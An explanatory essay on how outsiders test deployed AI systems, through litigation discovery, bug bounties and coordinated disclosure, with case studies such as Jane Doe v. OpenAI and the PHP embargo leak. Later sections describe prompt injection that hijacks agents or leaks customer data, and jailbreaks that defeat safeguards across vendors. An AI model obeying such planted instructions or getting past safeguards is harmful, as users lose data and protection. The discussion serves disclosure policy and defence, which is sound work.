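# Outside access to test deployed AI systems: disclosure, safe harbour and litigation discovery of model behaviour

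## Who tests deployed AI systems from outside, and what vendors keep secret

Outside testing of an AI system means examination by anyone other than the company that develops or operates it. That company, the vendor, controls the product people use, the software behind it and the records of what it has produced. Researchers and journalists want to test these products for dangerous or unfair behaviour, and people who believe a product has harmed them want evidence for a court. Vendors have reasons, some of them good, for restricting both groups' access. Software companies and security researchers spent years working out rules for a similar conflict, and courts have long had procedures for obtaining evidence from an unwilling party, but nobody designed those rules or procedures for AI models.

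A lawsuit filed in San Francisco in April 2026 illustrates what an outsider can see of a deployed AI system and what the vendor keeps. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She therefore had plenty of the system's output. He had also copied her into his emails with OpenAI, so she knew that the company had shut his account in August 2025, after its safety system flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and had then restored it. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (Edelson PC, 2026), her lawyers' request for emergency relief, lists what she lacked: the complete chat logs, the account records, OpenAI's internal messages about the flag and the reinstatement, and its file on her own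 complaint.

Doe's lawyers cited the title of one conversation, "Fetal suffocation calculation", as a sign that the man was planning violence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, offers a less alarming reading. The man believed that he had cured sleep apnea, and the title probably refers to a theory that a mother's apnea starves the fetus of oxygen. The post describes this reading as guesswork, and nobody could do more than guess without the chat log. On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to give the logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The logs record what ChatGPT wrote but not why it wrote it. Doe also blames the design of the underlying model, GPT-4o, and the evidence about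 that is in other material held by OpenAI.

### Three ways in

Independent researchers, who may be academics, journalists or hobbyists, either open an account as any customer would or ask the vendor for more access. They usually get query access, which lets them send inputs to a system and record its outputs. A major advantage of this arrangement is that the vendor does not choose the tester, although it can revoke the tester's access. Terms of service often forbid the inputs that a safety test needs, and companies sometimes suspend researchers who report flaws, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

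Contracted evaluators work under an agreement with the vendor, often before a model's release, and may see things that no customer sees, though how much they see varies widely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that many evaluators can still only query the model, and rarely get that access more than a few weeks before launch. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of access. The deepest would give evaluators more than twenty working days and might include the thresholds at which the vendor's safety filters trigger.

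In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to embed evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month, proposes giving evaluators access comparable to that of the vendor's senior staff. The two sides would agree on access rights before a review starts, so that the vendor could not narrow them once the evaluator found something worrying. In return, the vendor could log what the evaluator does and watch for misuse.

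*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that outside evaluations happen when companies opt in or pay for them, and that the company controls the terms either way. The OpenAI safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provided for outside evaluation where the company thought deeper testing was warranted, and then only "when available and feasible".

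A challenger is a party to a legal dispute who contests what an AI system did or how the vendor built it. Challengers do not need the vendor's consent, because a court can order the vendor to produce evidence. They are usually plaintiffs, but a criminal defendant who disputes the output of a forensic program is also a challenger. The number of challengers is growing quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers eight complaints against the company by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. A court can compel only evidence that bears on the dispute, and compulsion works less well when the company on trial bought its AI system from someone else. The vendor is then not a party to the case, and *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) notes that courts protect non-parties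 more strongly.

### The parts of a deployed system

Before a user's message reaches a chatbot's model, software typically combines it with system instructions, which set out the model's role and what it should avoid. The user normally never sees these instructions. A filter, often a smaller model, may check the message and block it. If the vendor runs several models, routing software picks the one that will answer. For example, OpenAI said that it had routed sensitive conversations to safer models (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*).

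The chosen model then computes its answer from its weights, the numbers (often many billions) it learned in training. It builds the answer a fragment of a word at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next fragment at each step. The vendor's settings determine how much chance affects the choice. Another filter may check the result before the user sees it, and the vendor stores the exchange in its output logs. "Deployed system" means all of these parts together.

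A harmful answer can therefore come from the weights, a careless line in the instructions, a filter that missed something or a router that sent the question to the wrong model. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which of these caused it. Repeating the question may not help, because the same input can produce a different output. The vendor may also have replaced the model, in which case the original can be tested only if somebody kept a snapshot, an unchanging copy of the model with its settings.

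| Part | What it is | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers; with suitable software, enough to run a full copy of the model | The vendor alone, except for open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| Activations and hidden probabilities | What the model computes on the way to an answer | Often nobody, though the vendor can compute them again from a snapshot and the original input |
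| System instructions | Standing text that steers the model | The vendor, and any business that builds its own product on the model |
| Filters, settings and routing | Software that blocks, adjusts or redirects | Mostly the vendor, sometimes the business customer |
| Output logs | Stored inputs and outputs | The vendor, for as long as it keeps them; users can usually see their own |
| Training data and internal documents | What the model learned from, and how staff designed and tested it | The vendor |

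Users' own copies of their conversations rarely fill the gaps. A Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself in 2025 had posted several hours of video of his ChatGPT conversations on YouTube. Collins and colleagues reported that, according to her estate's lawsuit, OpenAI declined to hand over the full history. Even a challenger who obtained every item in the table would still need expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure, which Cen and colleagues say vendors have and their opponents mostly lack.

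### Why vendors keep things secret

The commercial argument for secrecy is strongest for model weights. A leading model is very expensive to train, and anyone who copies the weights gets the result without paying for the research. A court order can't reliably recover the copies. Training methods are also worth protecting, since a rival who learns which data worked and which experiments failed can avoid repeating the failures. Meta said it withheld the mix of data used to train Llama 2 "for competitive reasons".

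Privacy differs from the other reasons for secrecy because the vendor can claim to be protecting someone else. People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a doctor, or no one. When a court orders a vendor to produce millions of conversations, the people who wrote them have no stake in the case and no chance to defend their information, an objection raised in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025). In that case, a copyright suit by newspapers, OpenAI told the court that no judge would make Google surrender millions of irrelevant Gmail messages.

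This is a good argument, but OpenAI has sometimes weakened it. In August 2026 the company defended itself against a privacy suit by arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms under which it may disclose users' prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). The two positions are in tension but don't contradict each other, because accepting a privacy policy is not quite the same as agreeing that a newspaper's lawyers may read one's chats. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California refused OpenAI's request, based on British Columbia's privacy law, to seal all the ChatGPT conversations of the person who had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province, which is itself suing OpenAI, opposed the sealing, and nobody there had asserted a privacy interest (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT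 conversations*, 2026).

Security is another reason to limit access, because sharing a model or dataset with more people creates more copies to steal and more ways for attackers to get in. Courts do not always accept this argument. In January 2025 a judge rejected OpenAI's security objections and ordered it to give a dataset used to train GPT-4 to lawyers for a group of authors. The order appears in Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*.

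The danger of publishing flaws is harder to dismiss. Anyone who reads a prompt that defeats a safeguard can use it until the vendor finds a fix. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the plaintiffs, not OpenAI, asked for narrow redactions covering "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives and other weapons. The judge withheld those conversations and ordered the release of the rest.

### The case for testing from outside

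A vendor that tests its own product decides what to look for, when to stop and what to publish. Stanford HAI compares this to companies grading their own homework, and adds that outsiders cannot check the results because companies do not release reproducible evaluations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, finds "systemic opacity" in the industry. It names third-party evaluation, with legal protection for the evaluators, as one of the main remedies.

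Even an entirely honest vendor will miss things, because its staff cannot foresee every way people in other countries and occupations will use the product. More outside testers would help, but not automatically, because few evaluators come from the Global South, according to research cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). A system can also perform well on average but badly for a particular claimant's group, so a general validation study may settle little in that claimant's case. A description of a system does not always reveal its faults either. Cen and colleagues give the example of FST, a program for analysing DNA evidence. An audit of its source code found a design choice that was not apparent from the documentation and that turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had the code only because a court had ordered its release.

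Testers need to examine a system, which they can do without the copying and publication that could cause most of the harm vendors fear. Much of the relevant law is meant to allow examination while limiting copying and publication.

### The legal terms

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights, training data and internal test results can all qualify. An American court can still order a vendor to disclose a trade secret in a lawsuit, but the judge may limit who sees it.

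Discovery, called disclosure in some countries, is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over evidence. In the US federal courts, the evidence must be relevant to somebody's claim or defence, and the burden of producing it must be proportionate to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court considers what is at stake, each side's resources, how important the evidence is and which side already has access to it. Vendors' own requests can also be refused as disproportionate. Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* (2025) reports that in February 2025 a judge refused OpenAI's request for material from a similar suit against Meta, finding the "broad swath of information" out of proportion to its needs.

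Cen and colleagues divide vendors' objections in the same way. Some dispute the value of the evidence, claiming that the published description of the system is enough, that the vendor's own studies are enough, or that a human made the real decision. Others object that producing the evidence would expose secrets, compromise privacy or take up engineers' time. Together, these objections can force a challenger to justify a request for access with facts that only access would supply, a problem Cen and colleagues call the "privatization of proof". Jane Doe was better placed than most challengers because her alleged stalker had copied her into the correspondence, so she could tell the judge exactly which internal decision she wanted records of.

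When a judge does order production, a protective order usually limits who may see confidential evidence and how they may use it. The one in the newspapers' suit forbids recipients to share material without permission or use it commercially, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Under the stricter label "attorneys' eyes only", a party's lawyers, usually just the outside ones, and approved experts may read a document, but the party itself may not. Sealing is separate and applies to documents filed with the court. The public can generally read these unless the side that wants secrecy gives specific reasons, which OpenAI failed to do in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

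These restrictions make judges more willing to order production, but they also stop lawyers from sharing what they learn with people outside the case. A lawyer who finds a dangerous flaw in protected material generally cannot warn other users, or tell a researcher who might confirm it, unless the vendor or the judge agrees.

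## How coordinated disclosure works for software flaws

Coordinated disclosure is the usual procedure in software security for making a flaw public without giving attackers a head start. The person who discovers the flaw, called the finder, reports it privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. The details become public once a fix is available to users or a deadline passes.

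*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a flaw broadly, as any condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation that has handled such cases since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC acts as a coordinator, a go-between that helps when a finder and a vendor cannot manage alone. Deployers also have a role, since they run the software and must install the fix. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a cloud company may both write and run software.

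### From discovery to credit

The finder first writes up the flaw in enough detail for the vendor to reproduce it and sends the report privately. Some vendors have no channel for such reports or never reply, in which case the finder can ask a coordinator to contact them. CERT/CC advises everyone to presume good faith at this stage, because a person who takes the trouble to report a flaw probably wants it fixed.

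A well-run vendor acknowledges the report quickly, so that the finder doesn't mistake a slow response for no response. Engineers then triage reports by trying to reproduce each flaw, setting aside reports that are mistaken or repeat known problems, and ranking the rest by urgency. A valid report may still wait, because few development teams have time to deal with each one as it arrives.

The finder and the vendor agree to keep the flaw secret for a period called an embargo. During the embargo, the vendor writes and tests a fix, which the finder often checks before release. Other companies that have built the faulty component into their products also need to know about the flaw. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more people are told and as the embargo gets longer. It treats evidence that attackers are already using the flaw as a strong reason to publish sooner.

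The vendor then releases the fix with an advisory, which usually names the finder. Credit is easy for the vendor to give, and many finders receive no other reward. The fix protects deployers only once they install it, and they need to do so before attackers study it to learn what was wrong and exploit the flaw.

### Standards and deadlines

Two international standards cover the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it investigates a report and repairs the flaw between those two steps. CERT/CC adapted its list of phases from the 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 30111. In its overview of the process, CERT/CC does not set a number of days for the embargo, and notes that complicated flaws and flaws that affect many companies take longer to resolve.

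Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the fix arrives in time, Project Zero withholds the details for up to 30 more days so that users can install it. In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced a trial addition to this "90+30" rule. Within about a week of each report, Project Zero now publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis explained that the maker of a component, such as a chip driver, often has a fix ready long before the companies that use the component pass it on. Early notice gives those companies a reason to ask for the fix. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported "mixed feelings" about the change (Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*).

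Project Zero has changed its terms several times, not always in the vendors' favour. It caused controversy by publishing flaws in Apple and Microsoft products when the companies missed its deadline. In response, it added a 14-day grace period in February 2015 for vendors with a fix already scheduled, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). Under a later change, the team would by default wait the full 90 days before publishing, even if the vendor had fixed the flaw early, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. The team wanted fixes to be thorough as well as fast, and it would return an incomplete fix to the vendor under the original report.

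On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 flaws from that year's reports that vendors had fixed. Vendors fixed 54 of them within 90 days, and the median time to a fix was 42 days. Another 44 reports were still within their deadline, and six had passed it without a fix. Five of those six concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, so a deadline does not guarantee a fix even when the finder works for the vendor.

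These figures can't show that the deadline caused the quick fixes, because there is no comparison group of vendors without a deadline. Users need the fix on their devices, and in 46 of the 57 cases Project Zero did not know when the first user's device had received it.

### The bargain and its rivals

The argument for coordinated disclosure runs roughly as follows:

1. Publishing a flaw before users can get a fix helps attackers more than it helps users.
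2. Usually only the vendor can write the fix, and it needs time.
3. A vendor under no pressure will often put the work off, because repairs are expensive and most of the harm from an unfixed flaw falls on its customers.
4. A vendor that expects publication on a known date will move faster, because an unfixed flaw would embarrass it and alarm those customers.
5. Somebody else may find the same flaw, so silence protects users only for a while.
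6. Therefore the finder should tell the vendor first, keep quiet for a limited time and then publish, whether or not a fix exists.

The finder of a flaw delays publishing it to give the vendor time to fix it. In exchange, the vendor gives up control over when the flaw becomes public, because the finder keeps the right to publish later. The arrangement depends on that right, since a finder who has signed it away, perhaps in return for a reward, can only try to persuade the vendor to act.

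Supporters of full disclosure, which means publishing everything at once, dispute that early publication mainly helps attackers. Attackers may already know about the flaw, in which case an embargo hides it only from potential victims. A user who learns of the problem can disconnect the software or switch to another product without waiting for the vendor. Publication also keeps the vendor from stalling. This argument is strong once attacks have begun or when users have a workaround, but much weaker when people cannot do without the software and can only wait for a fix. CERT/CC similarly warns that announcing a problem without a remedy can give attackers the advantage.

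The strongest argument for keeping a flaw secret permanently is that some users never install fixes. Some of them run devices that nobody can update, and publication leaves them at greater risk indefinitely. Many flaws also go unnoticed for years, and a vendor can repair one without revealing what it was. But secrecy only works if nobody else finds the flaw, which is less likely now that AI systems do much of the searching.

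Intelligence agencies have a different reason for keeping flaws secret, because they can exploit them. The US government decides whether to reveal flaws it finds through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks this process favours secrecy. Keeping a flaw secret can deprive everyone else of years to prepare, although outsiders rarely learn whether an agency knew about it.

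### HAWK: nobody to protect

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack, found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakened the scheme (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

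Anthropic could publish the attack in full at little risk because no production system used HAWK, as eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* notes. An embargo would have protected no one and would have delayed the experts who were judging the scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that an attack of this kind is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it works. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green welcomes the timing because cryptographers are still choosing the algorithms that will replace today's, so this is when they most need to know which ones fail.

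### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December 2026 are different, because people rely on the affected cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they have not named the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms that do not share the weaknesses.

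Withholding the methods seems right, because publishing them would endanger every organisation that had not yet replaced the affected algorithms. Each organisation has to make the replacement itself, which takes years, because no single vendor can fix a mathematical weakness and send the fix to everyone. US agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants the highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

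Withholding the names of the weak algorithms is harder to defend, although naming them would tell rival laboratories and hostile governments where to search. The public learned of the problem in pieces. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their replacement work immediately. The same day, it joined two other agencies in saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe security experts struggling to tell how serious the matter was while cryptocurrency prices plunged. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, reports that people speculated in the absence of details, including about whether banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

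The silence also hid little. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare wrote that the company had received a briefing and could not give all the details. In the same posts, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised readers to assume that the problem affected the two families of algorithms that today's web mostly relies on. Soghoian reports that another expert inferred a likely target from the algorithms the NSA flagged in its guidance. A capable attacker could follow the same clues, while ordinary companies that wanted to know which systems to replace first got no authoritative answer. Soghoian fears that the panic will lead to a rushed migration that takes important systems down.

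That same week, on 30 November, Anthropic published a separate result on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, after showing it to the government and to a review group of outside cryptographers. Experts could read the work, and they judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Few people can make that judgement about the withheld findings, and Soghoian understands that those who can have promised to keep quiet. The British agency's technology chief confirmed that the withheld discovery is new and valid, but his agency had learned of it through classified channels and he would not say which algorithms it affected.

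The companies have also not announced a date for publishing the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether or when the embargo will end. Two laboratories have already found such weaknesses separately, and they acknowledge in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read them later. Replacing the algorithms will not protect messages already collected, and the embargo helps only if the method stays secret for as long as their contents matter.

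### PHP: a leak before the fix

The maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of roughly 70% of websites, had known about one of two critical flaws since 2024. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) gives the PHP Foundation's account of what went wrong. Someone suggested how an attacker might exploit the flaw, but nobody found a concrete way to do it, and clearer problems took priority. The security team then drafted several repairs but could not agree on one. One draft broke compatibility with older programs, another made it easier to knock a server offline, and a third required changes to thousands of extensions. The work stalled and restarted for months, a delay that the foundation called "a structural failure".

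Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the security firm Calif built working exploits with help from AI in 2026 and reported them to the foundation. The fixes came out on 21 October. The two years before that are good evidence that knowing about a flaw privately, without a deadline, is not enough to get it fixed, even when the people responsible don't want to hide anything.

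The embargo broke on 20 October, when a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' catalogue numbers and the range of affected versions. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, notes that such information can help attackers even without technical details. Hours later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies spread.

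The PHP team had reserved the right to release early if details came out or attacks began. Constantin reports that it moved the release from 22 to 21 October, but Poireault says 21 October was always the planned date. The team didn't release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. An embargo that has partly failed can still be worth keeping for a few hours if people couldn't easily get the fix sooner.

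Attackers may have known about the flaws before the patches were released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded one four days before the patches. The software distributor Chainguard shipped fixes before the embargo lifted, which its chief executive justified by citing reports of exploitation. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up and that Chainguard was wrong to ship early. The disagreement matters because, if the attempts were real, the embargo's last four days left website operators unaware of a danger that some attackers already understood.

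Arghire reports that mass activity began quickly after the patches came out, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had installed. Even so, Whittaker concludes that the feared wave of mass hacks was largely averted. The leak may have helped a little, because it prompted the European Union's computer emergency team to warn organisations before the release to prepare to patch, and to consider isolating any exposed systems they could not patch immediately.

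### What the process presupposes

Coordinated disclosure requires a specific, identifiable defect that the finder can report and the vendor can reproduce and trace to a cause. In PHP, the causes were in the code for managing memory and handling errors. Engineers agreed on what was broken, so they could debate how best to fix it.

Coordinated disclosure also needs someone who can fix the flaw, because there is no reason to give time to a party that can't use it. The PHP team could write a patch once it had decided on a fix. Anthropic and OpenAI can replace the weak algorithms in their own systems but not in anyone else's, so their embargo depends on thousands of organisations that haven't agreed to anything.

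Finally, coordinated disclosure requires a test that shows the repair worked. For most software, the finder runs the original exploit against the new version to see whether it still succeeds. Project Zero relies on this kind of check when it sends an incomplete fix back to the vendor. Without such a test, the finder and vendor have no agreed way to tell when the flaw is gone. It is far from clear that a chatbot's bad answer can be tested this way, or even that there is a single defect to repair.

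## What counts as a reportable flaw in an AI system

The vendor of an AI system and the person who reports a problem with it may disagree about whether anything is broken, and people describe such problems with the overlapping terms "flaw", "incident", "hazard" and "vulnerability". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for reporting these problems, defines a flaw much as CERT/CC does, but includes violations of explicit or implicit policies on safety and other undesirable effects as well as security. An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers tend to say "hazard", while security specialists say "vulnerability" and usually have an attacker in mind.

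The tool sorts reports with two questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, and whether someone with bad intent could use it.

| | Someone could exploit it on purpose | No attacker involved |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has happened | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

All four are flaws, and a flaw can move from the bottom row to the top in an afternoon. The definition is very broad because it covers breaches of implicit policies. A vendor may never have promised that its product would treat men and women alike, but most users would expect it to. But almost anyone who dislikes an answer can point to some unwritten policy that it breaks. The definition therefore works well for deciding what people may report, but much less well for deciding what a vendor must repair.

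### Four problems and their repairs

If a shop's chatbot can look up orders and shows one customer another customer's address, it clearly has a defect. The cause may be a missing permission check in the software around the model, or a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction. The developer can fix the defect by denying the model access to other customers' records. The finder can then check the fix by repeating the original attempt, and no rewording will extract an address that the model never receives. Telling the model to keep addresses private is a weaker repair, because the model may not always follow the instruction, so passing one test would prove little.

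When a recruitment tool ranks women below equally qualified men, each ranking may look reasonable, so the bias appears only when somebody compares many of them. Whether it counts as a defect depends on the measure of fairness. One measure compares how often men and women reach the top of the list, and another how accurately the tool judges each group. A tool can pass one and fail the other. The vendor can retrain the model, and the employer can change what it asks the tool to look for, but nobody can say that either change worked unless the two sides have agreed on a measure, a sample and how large a gap is acceptable.

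Every current AI model sometimes makes invented or false statements, called hallucinations. A chatbot might, for example, give the wrong dose of a medicine. One wrong answer shows that the error is possible but gives almost no evidence of how often it happens. The vendor can make it rarer by retraining the model, connecting it to a reliable reference work or having it send people to a pharmacist. To check the repair, a tester would ask the question many times in many wordings, before and after the change. The error counts as fixed once its rate is low enough, and somebody has to decide how low that is for a question about medicine.

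The last case is a jailbreak that works on several vendors' models. A jailbreak is an input that defeats a model's safeguards, and it is a defect in the sense that each vendor built its safeguards to prevent this. Each vendor has to repair its own product, and nobody can update the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It is easy to test whether a fix blocks the exact wording, but the fix is nearly worthless if a small change gets around it. A better test is whether skilled people can find new variants that work, though a passing result holds only until someone finds one.

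Coordinated disclosure can handle the leaked address with hardly any changes. In the other three cases, the finder and the vendor would first have to agree on a test, and vendors have mostly declined to treat such problems as bugs.

### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors treat outside reports. They took the vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on its website, on the main platforms that host reporting programmes and through search engines. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the vendors (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The rest gave little more than a contact address.

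Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The researchers found 140 mentions of particular AI problems in those policies and recorded whether the vendor accepted or excluded each one. The study's percentages for individual problems are shares of these mentions and are based on small counts.

| Problem | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
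| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 90% figure for model extraction is based on only ten mentions, nine of them in the 90%, and most of the 264 vendors have no stated position on it. The figure for hallucination is 17% in the study's introduction and 14% in its results. One mention in seven is 14%, and the higher figure probably comes from dividing by the six exclusions instead. One more vendor accepting hallucination reports would raise the share to 25%, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact percentages.

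Vendors accept reports of problems that they can describe as a security breach, whether or not AI is involved, and they are keen to hear about threats to their own property. Google, for instance, justified accepting reports of model extraction by saying that models contain sensitive intellectual property. Vendors are less likely to accept reports about what a model tells people.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

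- Proactive vendors (46, or 17%) say which AI problems they want to hear about. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports with examples, guides or separate severity ratings. Another 29 simply add AI to their existing lists, and eight send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- Silent vendors (115, or 44%) have a way to report flaws but have not updated their policies for AI.
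- Restrictive vendors (103, or 39%) either refuse AI reports or have no channel at all.

"Restrictive" makes the last group sound more hostile than it is, because only seven of the 103 vendors explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and many may be young companies that have not set one up. Vendors whose policies do not mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy, yet it had repaired a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code.

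The study also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving these vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the incident database relies heavily on news stories. Journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a security flaw that a vendor quietly fixed.

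### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept now

Piao and colleagues, whose study covers policies up to August 2025, listed OpenAI among the companies that sent AI problems to an unpaid channel. OpenAI's policy has changed a good deal since. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk but are not security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's AI agent, a product that can act for the user, for example in a web browser. The hijacking must work at least half the time. This threshold is one way to handle a system that behaves differently on each run, but it excludes an attack that succeeds one time in ten, which could still do great damage if the attacker can try it on thousands of people.

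That programme still excludes jailbreaks, along with general ways around the content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety. OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The false medical answer might meet the first condition but not the second.

Anthropic limits its public bounty to its infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives an email address where people can report these problems without a reward. That month, Anthropic (2026) also closed an older, separate disclosure programme and directed its users to the bounty.

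Google started a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google encourages people to report them elsewhere. But Longpre and colleagues, who examined the reporting form in January 2026, say that Google accepts three of four kinds of prompt attack and sends only the fourth, content violations, to other channels. By that account, a planted instruction that makes a Google product leak someone's email would be eligible for a reward, while one that makes it write something offensive would not.

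OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through private programmes. Both programmes cover biological threats, including weapons, and reward universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across a wide range of questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new one, and OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 in July 2026. Both companies choose participants from applicants and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

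### Is a bad answer a bug?

Vendors give several reasons for excluding model outputs. In their policies, some called the behaviour expected or said nobody had shown any security impact. Meta cited problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". OpenAI argued that model safety problems were poorly suited to a bounty because they were not separate defects it could fix directly, and that solving them often took substantial research.

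Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives practical reasons for excluding jailbreaks from bug bounties. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it, which makes its impact hard to judge. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. If a technique has endless variations, a company could keep paying for new ones without making its product much safer.

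The best-known version of this objection is that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", a phrase that the study by Piao and colleagues uses in its title. It appears in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, where Google contrasts a security loophole, which needs a fix, with a feature that people can misuse, which needs protection against large-scale misuse. Google was explaining why the remedy would be different, but it still wanted to know about abuse risks, which the programme invites people to report.

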